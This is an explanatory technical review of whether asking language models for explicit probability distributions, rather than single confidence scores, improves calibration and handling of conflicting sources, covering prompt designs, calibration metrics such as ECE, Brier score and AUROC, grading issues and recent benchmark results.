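# Does asking a language model for an explicit probability distribution make it better calibrated or more cautious about conflicting evidence?

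## What is asked of the model: an answer, a confidence score or a full distribution

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People ask these models factual questions, often along with documents found by a search, and some of the answers are wrong. If each answer came with the probability that it is correct, a clinic could, for example, send doubtful diagnoses to a physician. The probabilities would need to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the answers given a 70% probability are correct.

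Whether the model gives a number, and what that number refers to, depends on the prompt, the text that sets the model its task. In an invented example, a user asks what year a dam opened and supplies three documents. Two are blogs that give 1968, and the third is a public registry that gives 1971. Most people would trust a public registry more than a blog.

### Four requests

| Request | What the prompt asks for | Illustrative reply |
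|---|---|---|
| Answer-only prompt | The answer, with no statement of confidence | 1968 |
| Stated confidence | The answer and one number for the chance that it is right | 1968: 0.85 |
| Top-k prompt (here k = 2) | A fixed number k of guesses, each with its own probability | 1968: 0.80; 1971: 0.30 |
| Stated distribution | All candidate answers, with probabilities that sum to 1 | 1968: 0.55; 1971: 0.40; None of the above: 0.05 |

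These replies are illustrations, and a real model might produce quite different numbers. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared all four requests in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* and printed the wording of the three that ask for numbers. Each of those three prompts tells the model to reason step by step and finish with a short structured record of answers and confidences. The distribution prompt also tells the model to propose fewer than five answers, always include "None of the above", and make the confidences sum to 1. With a top-k or distribution prompt, the entry with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

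The probabilities in the table's top-k reply add up to 1.10. The dam cannot have opened in both years, so they should total no more than 1, but a top-k prompt doesn't require this. A researcher could divide each number by 1.10 afterwards, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Wang and colleagues preferred to require a fixed total in the prompt. They reasoned that a model that has to divide a fixed total among the answers will compare them while it is still working on them, and that a model that gives one number for one guess may never consider the alternatives.

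An open question needs a "None of the above" entry because it has no complete list of answers. Both the blogs and the registry may be wrong about the dam, and without the entry the model would have to assign the 0.05 in the table to one of the two years. A multiple-choice question already lists its options, so it doesn't need the entry for this purpose.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models give an answer and its probability either in one reply or in two successive turns. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also uses two steps, but with verbal labels. The model sees its earlier answer and picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked for five estimates of a single probability, with weights that sum to 1. This can be mistaken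 for a distribution over answers, but in the dam example it would give five estimates of how likely 1968 is and no probability for 1971.

### Probabilities without asking

An answer alone, such as "1968", gives no probability to check. Wang and colleagues therefore report accuracy for answer-only prompts (0.714 for GPT-4.1 across three multiple-choice sets) but leave every confidence measure blank. To score an answer-only prompt for calibration, a researcher has to get the probability in one of two other ways.

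One is to read it from the model. Before each token, the model's output layer assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the prompt offers lettered options, (A) 1968 and (B) 1971, the researcher looks up the log-probabilities z of the two letters and rescales them so that they sum to 1. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) sets out the procedure, which uses the softmax function:

p(A) = exp(z(A)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B))]

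If options A and B have log-probabilities of −0.4 and −1.6, their normalized probabilities are about 0.77 and 0.23. The probability of a free-text answer is usually the product of its token probabilities. If "1968" consists of the tokens "19" and "68", with probabilities 0.95 and 0.70, the answer's probability is about 0.67.

The product of an answer's token probabilities measures uncertainty about the wording as well as the claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. A model that is sure of the year may still split its probability among "1968", "in 1968" and "the late sixties, probably 1968", leaving little for each. Lettered options avoid most of this problem. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) also avoid most of it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether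 it is true or false, and reading off the probability of "True".

The other way is to ask the question several times, with the model choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and count how often each answer appears. If seven replies out of ten give 1968, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. Tian and colleagues sampled ten replies per question, partly because the companies that ran many of the models did not disclose token probabilities. Using twenty samples for one model did not meaningfully improve calibration. They used a second model call to decide which replies counted as the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter test, which groups two replies only if each entails the other.

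A method can combine these families. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model start writing its confidence, stops it after "0.", and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. If the digit 8 has probability 0.6 and the digit 5 has probability 0.4, the model would most likely write 0.8. Averaging uses the midpoint of each digit's range, so 8 counts as 0.85 and 5 as 0.55, and the result is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.73.

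Earlier comparisons disagree about which of these numbers is the better guide, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes. Its own experiments show that the result can depend on the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models and found almost no correlation (0.086) between stated confidence and the other signals it measured (agreement among samples and a reading of the models' internal states). This matters for any claim that a stated distribution is better calibrated than an answer-only prompt, because the comparison changes both what the model is asked and where the number comes from.

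### How researchers came to ask

In May 2022, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, further training to write down its confidence in its answers, which they called "verbalized probability". They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. They then tested the model on new kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms; lower is better), against 37.4 for GPT-3's token probabilities without further training. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did worse, 15.5 against 10.4. The skill carried over only in part, but a model could evidently learn to state a usable confidence number.

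Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used token probabilities to measure confidence. They worked mainly with models of up to 52 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. The largest models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but judging their own free-text answers was harder. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, close to 50%, that an answer was true. Adding examples improved the calibration, and on short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them.

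In another of their experiments, replacing one of the options with "none of the above" lowered accuracy markedly, and even the largest model chose that option too seldom. A stated distribution for an open question relies on a similar entry to cover the answers it doesn't list. The 2022 result concerns token probabilities in models that are now very old, so it may not carry over, but it is a reason to check how much probability a model puts on that entry.

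By 2023 the models in wide use were chat assistants, further trained on human ratings of their replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This training tends to concentrate probability on the reply people prefer, regardless of how likely it is to be correct, which makes token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. Tian and colleagues therefore prompted models to state their confidence as a number, with no special training, and found this number usually better calibrated than the frequency of answers over repeated samples. They based the top-k prompt on psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering the opposite of what they believed. The distribution that Wang and colleagues ask for also has a fixed total and an entry for all unlisted answers. They report that one earlier paper, from 2024, had tried distributions, but only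 on questions with a closed list of answers.

Models can still be overconfident when asked to state their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report confidence close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

### Two kinds of conflict

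None of these early studies gave the model documents that contradict each other, as the dam question does. The dam question is a case of source conflict, in which two or more supplied sources support incompatible answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) separates this from context-memory conflict, in which a supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. If a model has learned that the dam opened in 1968 and the user supplies only the registry, the conflict is between context and memory. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that a common cause of such conflicts is that the facts have changed since training.

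The two can occur together, and then they are hard to tell apart. If a model given all three documents answers 1968, it may have followed the majority, or it may have repeated what it had already learned and would have given the same answer without the documents. To isolate source conflict, an experimenter must use facts the model cannot have seen before or check what it answers without the documents. The order of the documents can also affect the answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 cases of conflict within the supplied text and found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence. A model may therefore reject what the registry says only because the registry comes third.

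Not every conflict involves an error. The same study lists six types of conflict, including ambiguity and differences over time. For example, the reservoir may have begun to fill in 1968 and officially opened in 1971. The best reply would then give both years and explain them, but the four requests in the table leave little room for that. The discussion below assumes that "opened" has one meaning and that only one of the two years can be right.

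### Calibration and caution

Calibration is different from caution. It is measured over many answers, so a single reply can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly is well calibrated if it states 0.95 confidence on each. If it states 0.55 instead, it is more cautious but badly calibrated.

"Cautious" is ambiguous. It can mean that the top probability is lower, such as 0.55 for 1968 where another prompt produced 0.85. It can also mean that the reply mentions that the sources disagree, which is called conflict recognition, or that the model gives no year at all, which is called abstention.

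A model can lower its confidence or warn the user about a conflict without doing both. The distribution in the table puts 0.40 on 1971, and an attentive reader might guess that some document supports that year. But a model with no documents and only a vague memory of an obscure dam could produce the same three numbers. The answer "The registry gives 1971, but both blogs give 1968, so 1968, with probability 0.95" reports the disagreement in full but is not cautious in the first sense. Some models may also detect a conflict without reporting it, which doesn't help the user. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found signs of latent awareness inside models that still fall short in resolving such conflicts.

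Whether a model should abstain depends partly on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the probabilities don't include. Suppose a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses two, and a pass scores zero. Answering with probability p of being right then scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds, so at 0.55 the model should pass. If a wrong answer loses only one point, the threshold drops to one half, and the model should answer at 0.55.

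Ghosh and colleagues used the first of these scoring rules. They gave their five models 500 questions from each of six sets of factual and mathematical problems, once asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 and once letting the model answer or pass. Of the 15,000 stated confidences, 13,121 were 90 or higher. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct earns 0.7 points on average, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would answer all of these questions. The models passed on 26.8% of them. The models were small, the study supplied no conflicting sources, and it compared a single score with a pass option, not with a distribution. Even so, it shows that a model can state high confidence when asked for a score and decline the same question when allowed to pass.

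A refusal also may not show whether the model used the sources. A model might write "The year cannot be determined" after weighing the registry against the blogs, or without using any of the three.

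## How the calibration of stated probabilities is measured

Calibration can only be measured over many answers, so researchers collect hundreds or thousands, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the results with the stated probabilities. They mostly use three measures, and one can improve while another stays the same or gets worse.

### Ten answers under three measures

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Each bin b has an average confidence, conf(b), and a share of right answers, acc(b). ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by its share n(b)/N of all answers:

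ECE = Σ [n(b)/N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence, c⁺, than a randomly chosen wrong one, c⁻. The formula in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counts ties as one half:

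AUROC = Pr(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × Pr(c⁺ = c⁻)

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets six right. All ten fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 0.9 and the accuracy is 0.6, so ECE is 0.30. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 3.30. Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33. AUROC is 0.5 because the right and wrong answers all have the same stated confidence.

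Now suppose a different prompt leads the same model to give the same ten answers at 60% each. ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.5. A user who reads 60% will correctly expect four errors in ten, but can't tell which four answers are wrong. A clinic that wanted to send the doubtful answers to a physician would have to send all ten or none.

| Stated confidence for ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
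|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the model states lower probabilities for answers that are more often wrong. Its ECE is also 0, so only the other two measures distinguish it from a model that states 60% every time.

Most models are overconfident, so a prompt that only lowers their stated probabilities will make them look better calibrated even if it draws out no further knowledge. Asking for a distribution tends to lower the top probability because the model has to divide a fixed total among several answers. A lower ECE alone therefore can't show that the model weighed the alternatives. AUROC must also rise, or the Brier score must fall by more than the lower probabilities alone would explain.

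Something close to this has happened in practice, though through training rather than prompting. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with confidence targets drawn from its own success rates. On eight general-reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, ECE then fell from 0.469 to 0.255 and the Brier score from 0.452 to 0.292. AUROC fell too, from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence had become a worse guide to which answers to trust. (On mathematics itself, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799.)

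ECE also has no sign. If a model gets six of ten answers right, its ECE is 0.30 whether it gave each answer 30% or 90%, although 30% is far too low and 90% is too high. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the plain average of p − y, which is +0.30 for the overconfident model and −0.30 for the underconfident one. Without this average, "better calibrated" could mean that a model has become either more or less cautious.

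### What the Brier score combines

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. If an answer is right with probability q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q, and the second doesn't depend on the stated probability. In the first row of the table, the two terms are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which add up to 0.33. Changing the stated probability to 60% removes the 0.09 and leaves 0.24.

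When the confidences vary, a researcher can split the score further, following a method from weather forecasting that Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The last row of the table has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.24, so its Brier score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

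The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models. A model with 95% accuracy scores 0.0475 if it assigns 95% to every answer, even though those probabilities don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with 60% accuracy can match that score only if its probabilities separate the two very well. This is less of a problem when comparing two prompts, provided the accuracy stays the same.

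### Scoring the whole distribution

A stated distribution contains more than the probability of the top answer. To score all of it, one takes the squared difference for every option and adds them up:

Brier score of a distribution = Σ (p(k) − y(k))²

Here y(k) is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Take the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the first answer is right, the score is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. If the second is right, it is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86, and if the third is right, it is 1.26. The one-answer score uses only the 0.6, so it is 0.36 whether the second or the third answer is right. Only the whole-distribution score gives the model credit for ranking the second answer above the third.

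The two versions of the Brier score also have different scales, 0 to 1 for a single answer and 0 to 2 for a distribution. On a two-option question, the distribution score is exactly double the single-answer score. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of open models on the Spanish examination for medical specialists, uses the distribution version alongside ECE and AUROC. Its Brier scores are therefore not directly comparable with those from a study that scored one confidence per answer.

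A stated distribution is hard to compare with a single confidence, because the single confidence doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. A researcher has to either assume a division or ignore that part of the distribution. Dividing the rest evenly would turn a stated confidence of 0.6 into (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which scores 1.04 if the second answer is right, while the real distribution scores 0.86. Most comparisons score only the top answer, which is fair to both prompts but leaves out the most distinctive part of the distribution, the probabilities it gives to the other answers.

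ECE also depends on whether every option counts as a forecast or only the top answer does. Suppose a model answers ten questions with four options each, putting 0.9 on its top answer and a thirtieth on each of the others, and its top answer is right six times. Its ECE is 0.30 if only the top answers are scored, but 0.15 if all 40 probabilities are, because the 30 small probabilities are on average only 0.10 too low and outnumber the ten large ones. The ECE halves even though the model's forecasts are the same.

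### Bins and round numbers

The choice of bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 0.90 confidence, all correct, and ten with 1.00 confidence, of which eight are correct. With bins of width 0.1, all twenty answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.90, so ECE is 0.05. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall in separate bins. Their gaps of 0.10 and 0.20 no longer offset each other, and ECE is 0.15.

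Bins matter so much because models use very few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for an answer and a single confidence score from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, grade-school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers, and each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right in 85% of those cases.

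Nearly all the stated confidences fall on a few high values, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers at once. Dai and Wang calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on the general-knowledge set in three ways from the same answers and confidences. It was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. A difference of 0.03 between two prompts is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports several binnings or uses the Brier score, which needs no bins.

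The scale in the prompt also affects calibration. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, average ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A separate measure of how well confidence tracked errors also improved, so the gain didn't come only from lower stated confidence. When they asked for a number from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models still gave numbers near the top of the scale, and confidence tracked errors less well. A reply of 90 on that scale should mean 0.75, but the models seem to give 90 largely because it is a familiar number.

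AUROC needs no bins, but ties still affect it. If a model states 95 for most of its answers, most pairs tie, and each tie counts as one half, which moves the result towards 0.5. Asking for a distribution may produce fewer ties just because the prompt leads the model to write less rounded numbers. That would help anyone ranking answers by confidence, provided the answers given higher numbers are more likely to be correct.

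### Who decides that an answer is right

All these measures require deciding whether each answer is correct. This is simple for a lettered option, but for free text the researcher needs a rule or a judge, and mistakes by either affect the calibration figures.

One older rule for judging whether a reply is right uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the reply and a reference answer share in the same order, relative to their lengths. According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), earlier work counted a reply as right if its score exceeded 0.3. In the dam example, with "1971" as the reference, "The dam opened in 1971" scores 0.33 and passes. "According to the public registry, the dam opened in 1971" scores 0.18 and fails, although it is the better reply. If the reference is the whole sentence "The dam opened in 1971", the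 wrong reply "The dam opened in 1968" scores 0.8 and passes.

Grading by word overlap can also favor one measure of confidence over another. A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer replies get lower confidence. ROUGE-L also tends to mark longer replies as wrong, which makes that low confidence look justified. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that reply length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, looked competitive under word-based grading but came last when a language model did the grading. The choice of grader could therefore change the result of a comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence.

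Most recent studies use a language model to judge whether answers are correct. These judges agree with each other fairly well. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), three judges regraded the same 200 free-text answers to medical questions about images, and each pair agreed on 89.5% to 95.5% of them. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), two judges gave identical scores in 93 of 100 cases, and in five of the other seven the difference didn't change the verdict. Ghosh and colleagues had a person check 200 automatic grades, and 195 were correct. In the other five, the software had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting.

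If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of all answers, measured accuracy drops by five percentage points, and the ECE of an overconfident model can rise by 0.05. Several of the differences between methods are no larger than that.

### What "right" means when sources conflict

Conflicting sources raise a harder problem, because even a perfect grader needs a standard for what counts as correct, and there are at least three. The simplest is the truth, so in the dam example, 1971 is right if the dam opened in 1971. But a model that has only the three documents might reason well from them and still choose the wrong year.

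A second standard is the answer that the evidence supports. A careful reader of the two blogs and the registry would probably say 1971, so a grader could count 1971 as right even if the true year was different. This standard tests how the model uses its sources, but someone has to judge how much more to trust a registry than a blog. It also doesn't determine what probability the model should state, because two careful readers may agree on 1971 but disagree on whether to give it 0.6 or 0.9.

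In an artificial world, the experimenter can calculate the probability exactly. Suppose the dam must have opened in either 1968 or 1971, and both years were equally likely before anyone read the documents. The registry is right 90% of the time, each blog is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the true year is 1971, the chance that the registry gives 1971 and both blogs give 1968 is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true year is 1968, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior probability of 1971 (its probability given the documents) is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.80, even though two of the three sources give 1968. If the second blog only copied the first, it adds no evidence, and the posterior probability rises to 0.86.

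With an exact posterior, an experimenter can check a single reply, which calibration measures can't do. In this world, a probability of 0.80 on 1971 is correct given the evidence, even when the dam opened in 1968, while a reply that puts 0.55 on 1968 is wrong. One experiment on majority selection works this way. However, real documents don't come with known error rates, so skill in the artificial world may not carry over to them.

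Measured calibration also depends on the mix of test questions, and the mix in a conflict benchmark seldom matches what users encounter. If a benchmark includes only cases where most sources are wrong, a model that assigns 70% to the majority answer will look badly overconfident. The same model might be well calibrated on ordinary search results, where the majority is often right.

### Recent measurements of stated confidence

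ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests commercial models on a single stated confidence per answer. It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: physical scenarios, exact calculations, words at specific positions in well-known books, and facts unavailable to the models, such as the color of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models had to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prompt defined 25 as guessing among the four options. Each of 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 answered every question three times. The questions include no sources, conflicting or otherwise, and the prompt doesn't request a distribution.

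A model that guessed at random and gave 25% as its confidence each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
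| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini tied for the best score, but Claude gained more from varying its confidence. If Claude had stated its own accuracy, 76%, for every question, it would have scored about 0.18, so varying its confidence lowered its score by about 0.08. Gemini would have scored 0.14 by the same method, so varying its confidence lowered its score by only 0.04. It reached 0.103 mainly by being right more often. Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored about 0.24 with a constant 58%, slightly better than with the confidences it gave.

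The human result comes from one person in one sitting, with internet access and a minute per question, and the gap between 0.103 and 0.105 is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model. These results are therefore weak evidence that the two best models beat people at this. The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25%, reasoning that dropping refusals would favor models that refuse the hard questions. Many of the refusals came from copyright concerns about reproducing words from a book, not from doubt about the answer.

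ConfidenceBench measures one kind of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds across all 30 pairings of their five small models with their six question sets. The first was stated confidence, which for this comparison was one of five verbal labels that the researchers converted to a probability. The second was sampling consensus, the agreement among ten sampled answers. The third was an internal probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state before answering to predict whether the model's sampled answers will disagree.

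All three kinds were available for only 842 test questions in ten of the cells. The models answered 28% of these correctly.

| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consensus | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks best by ECE and sampling consensus worst, but the order reverses under the Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten cells it never went above 0.50. Sampling consensus had twice the resolution but used about ten times as much computation. The results also depend on the choice of bins, since the probe looks clearly worse than stated confidence with 15 bins and about equal with ten.

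Ghosh and colleagues also appear to have adjusted the stated confidences within each cell before scoring them, so the low ECE probably describes corrected numbers. The raw numbers were unstable. A percentage and a verbal label for the same answer had a rank correlation of only 0.13, and the researchers had required at least 0.60 to treat stated confidence as one stable quantity. Models of this size and age may be a poor guide to current ones, but the reversal follows from how the measures work and can happen with any model.

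### Whether a model can describe its own uncertainty

A stated distribution can be compared with the model's accuracy or with how often the model gives each answer when sampled repeatedly. In the second comparison, if a model answers 1968 in seven samples out of ten and 1971 in three, a distribution that faithfully reflects its uncertainty would put about 0.7 on 1968, whether or not 1968 is correct.

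Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, introduced SelfReflect, a measure of this faithfulness. They sample 50 answers from a model and also ask it for one summary of what it might answer. Then they sample another answer, blank out a word, and ask a second model to guess the word, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses should match. SelfReflect is the average distance between the two sets over many words, answers and questions, so a lower score is better.

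The measure can detect fairly fine differences. In 95% of cases, it ranked a summary that says which answer is likely and which is merely possible above one that gives only the majority answer. It ranked summaries with percentages above bare lists of the same options in 83% of cases, compared with 38% for a language model acting as judge. But a language model judge did better on individual questions when the summaries were little more than percentages on four lettered options.

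Kirchhof and colleagues used this measure to test 16 chat models on three sets of factual questions, with no sources supplied. Asking a model to list all the answers it considers possible did not reliably score better than asking for a single answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, the single answer scored 0.091 (lower is better), the list 0.094, and a list after step-by-step reasoning 0.096. Only a summary of actual samples did better, scoring 0.084 with 20 samples. Four models trained for reasoning showed the same pattern.

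One reason is that when a model always gives the same answer to a question, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half of the questions, that plain answer is a perfect summary of its responses. When asked to reason about the possibilities, the model often named alternatives that it would hardly ever have given as answers. In a separate check, this happened on 36% of questions.

This is relevant to stated distributions because a prompt for one also asks the model to survey its possible answers in a single reply. The model may make up the alternatives and their probabilities as it writes, and they may have little to do with what it would answer if asked again. They could still be useful, since the reasoned lists contained the true answer for 74% of questions, compared with 71% for the plain answers and 76% for the summaries of samples. A model that always says 1968 and reports complete certainty is faithful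 but may be wrong, so a faithful model isn't necessarily calibrated. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Kirchhof and colleagues asked mostly for descriptions in words, so a current model that has to write numbers with a fixed total might do better.

### Correcting a stated distribution afterwards

If a model's stated probabilities are too high by a regular amount, a researcher can correct them without finding a better prompt. The standard method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant τ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A τ above 1 flattens the distribution, and a τ below 1 sharpens it. The researcher picks the τ that works best on a set of questions with known answers, then applies it to new questions.

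A stated distribution contains only probabilities, not raw scores. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that feeding these probabilities into the softmax function as though they were raw scores makes the distribution much too flat. Complete certainty between two options, (0, 1), becomes (0.27, 0.73), and with five options, the certain one becomes 0.40. The search for the temperature τ then sharpens the distribution again, even when the model was overconfident to begin with.

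Their remedy is to take the logarithm of each stated probability first and use that as the raw score. This amounts to raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling:

corrected p(i) = p(i)^(1/τ) / Σ p(k)^(1/τ)

With τ = 2, the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The answers stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. The rescaling also fixes distributions that don't sum to 1, which were common at the time. Probabilities from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, summed to 1 in 75% of replies with two categories and 58% with sixty.

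Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tested this correction with two older Claude models and Mixtral on three classification tasks: whether a film review is positive, which of six emotions a sentence expresses, and which of 60 commands a user gives a voice assistant. ECE fell in all nine combinations of model and task. It fell from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral on emotions and from 0.111 to 0.078 for Claude 3 on voice commands. On film reviews, Claude 3 was underconfident, with a best τ of 0.64, and the correction reduced its ECE from 0.052 to 0.010. The study applied the correction to one kind of request, did not compare that request with one for a single score, and used no texts from conflicting sources.

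The same correction works for a single stated confidence, with "right" and "wrong" as the two options. In the ten-answer example, a τ of about 5.4 turns every 0.9 into 0.6 and lowers ECE from 0.30 to 0 without a new prompt. AUROC doesn't change because the correction keeps the confidences in the same order. So if a distribution prompt has a lower ECE than a single score but the same AUROC, correcting the single scores with one constant τ might have lowered ECE as much. A fairer test would correct both sets of numbers on the same held-out questions and then compare their Brier scores.

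The correction requires known answers to similar questions, and Wang, Szarvas and colleagues used roughly 2,000 to 5,000 of them per task. There may be none for conflicting documents on a subject that nobody has checked. The correction also cannot restore an answer that the model left out. For example, if the model gives 1971 a probability of 0, it remains 0 for every value of τ.

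## Whether a stated distribution is better calibrated than a single confidence score

In the most direct comparison so far, Wang and colleagues found that stated distributions had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE) than single confidence scores for every model they prompted without further training. Most of the gain came from questions that the models usually got wrong. On one set of easier questions, the single score was often better calibrated. The questions came with no documents, so the study tested how well models judge their own knowledge and did not test how they handle conflicting sources.

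### One guess or several

The first evidence came from top-k prompts. Tian and colleagues compared prompts for one, two and four guesses on five chat models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B). The questions covered trivia (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also corrected every set of confidences with temperature scaling, fitted on a fifth of the questions, which shows how much of any gain could have come from rescaling by a single constant.

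| GPT-4 | ECE | ECE after correction | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one guess | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.081 |
| SciQ, one guess | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 |
| SciQ, four guesses | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 |
| TruthfulQA, one guess | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.227 |
| TruthfulQA, four guesses | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.245 |

Before correction, asking for four guesses gave a lower ECE than asking for one in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exceptions were all on TriviaQA, where the models were already fairly well calibrated. After correction, most of GPT-4's gain disappeared. On SciQ, its ECE advantage from four guesses shrank from 0.145 to 0.025, and its Brier score was worse with four guesses than with one. Across all 15 combinations, the corrected Brier score was better with four guesses in nine and worse in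 six.

Asking for more alternatives did not help either. After correction, two guesses had a lower ECE than four in 14 of the 15 combinations. If considering alternatives improves a model's judgment, one alternative seems to be enough.

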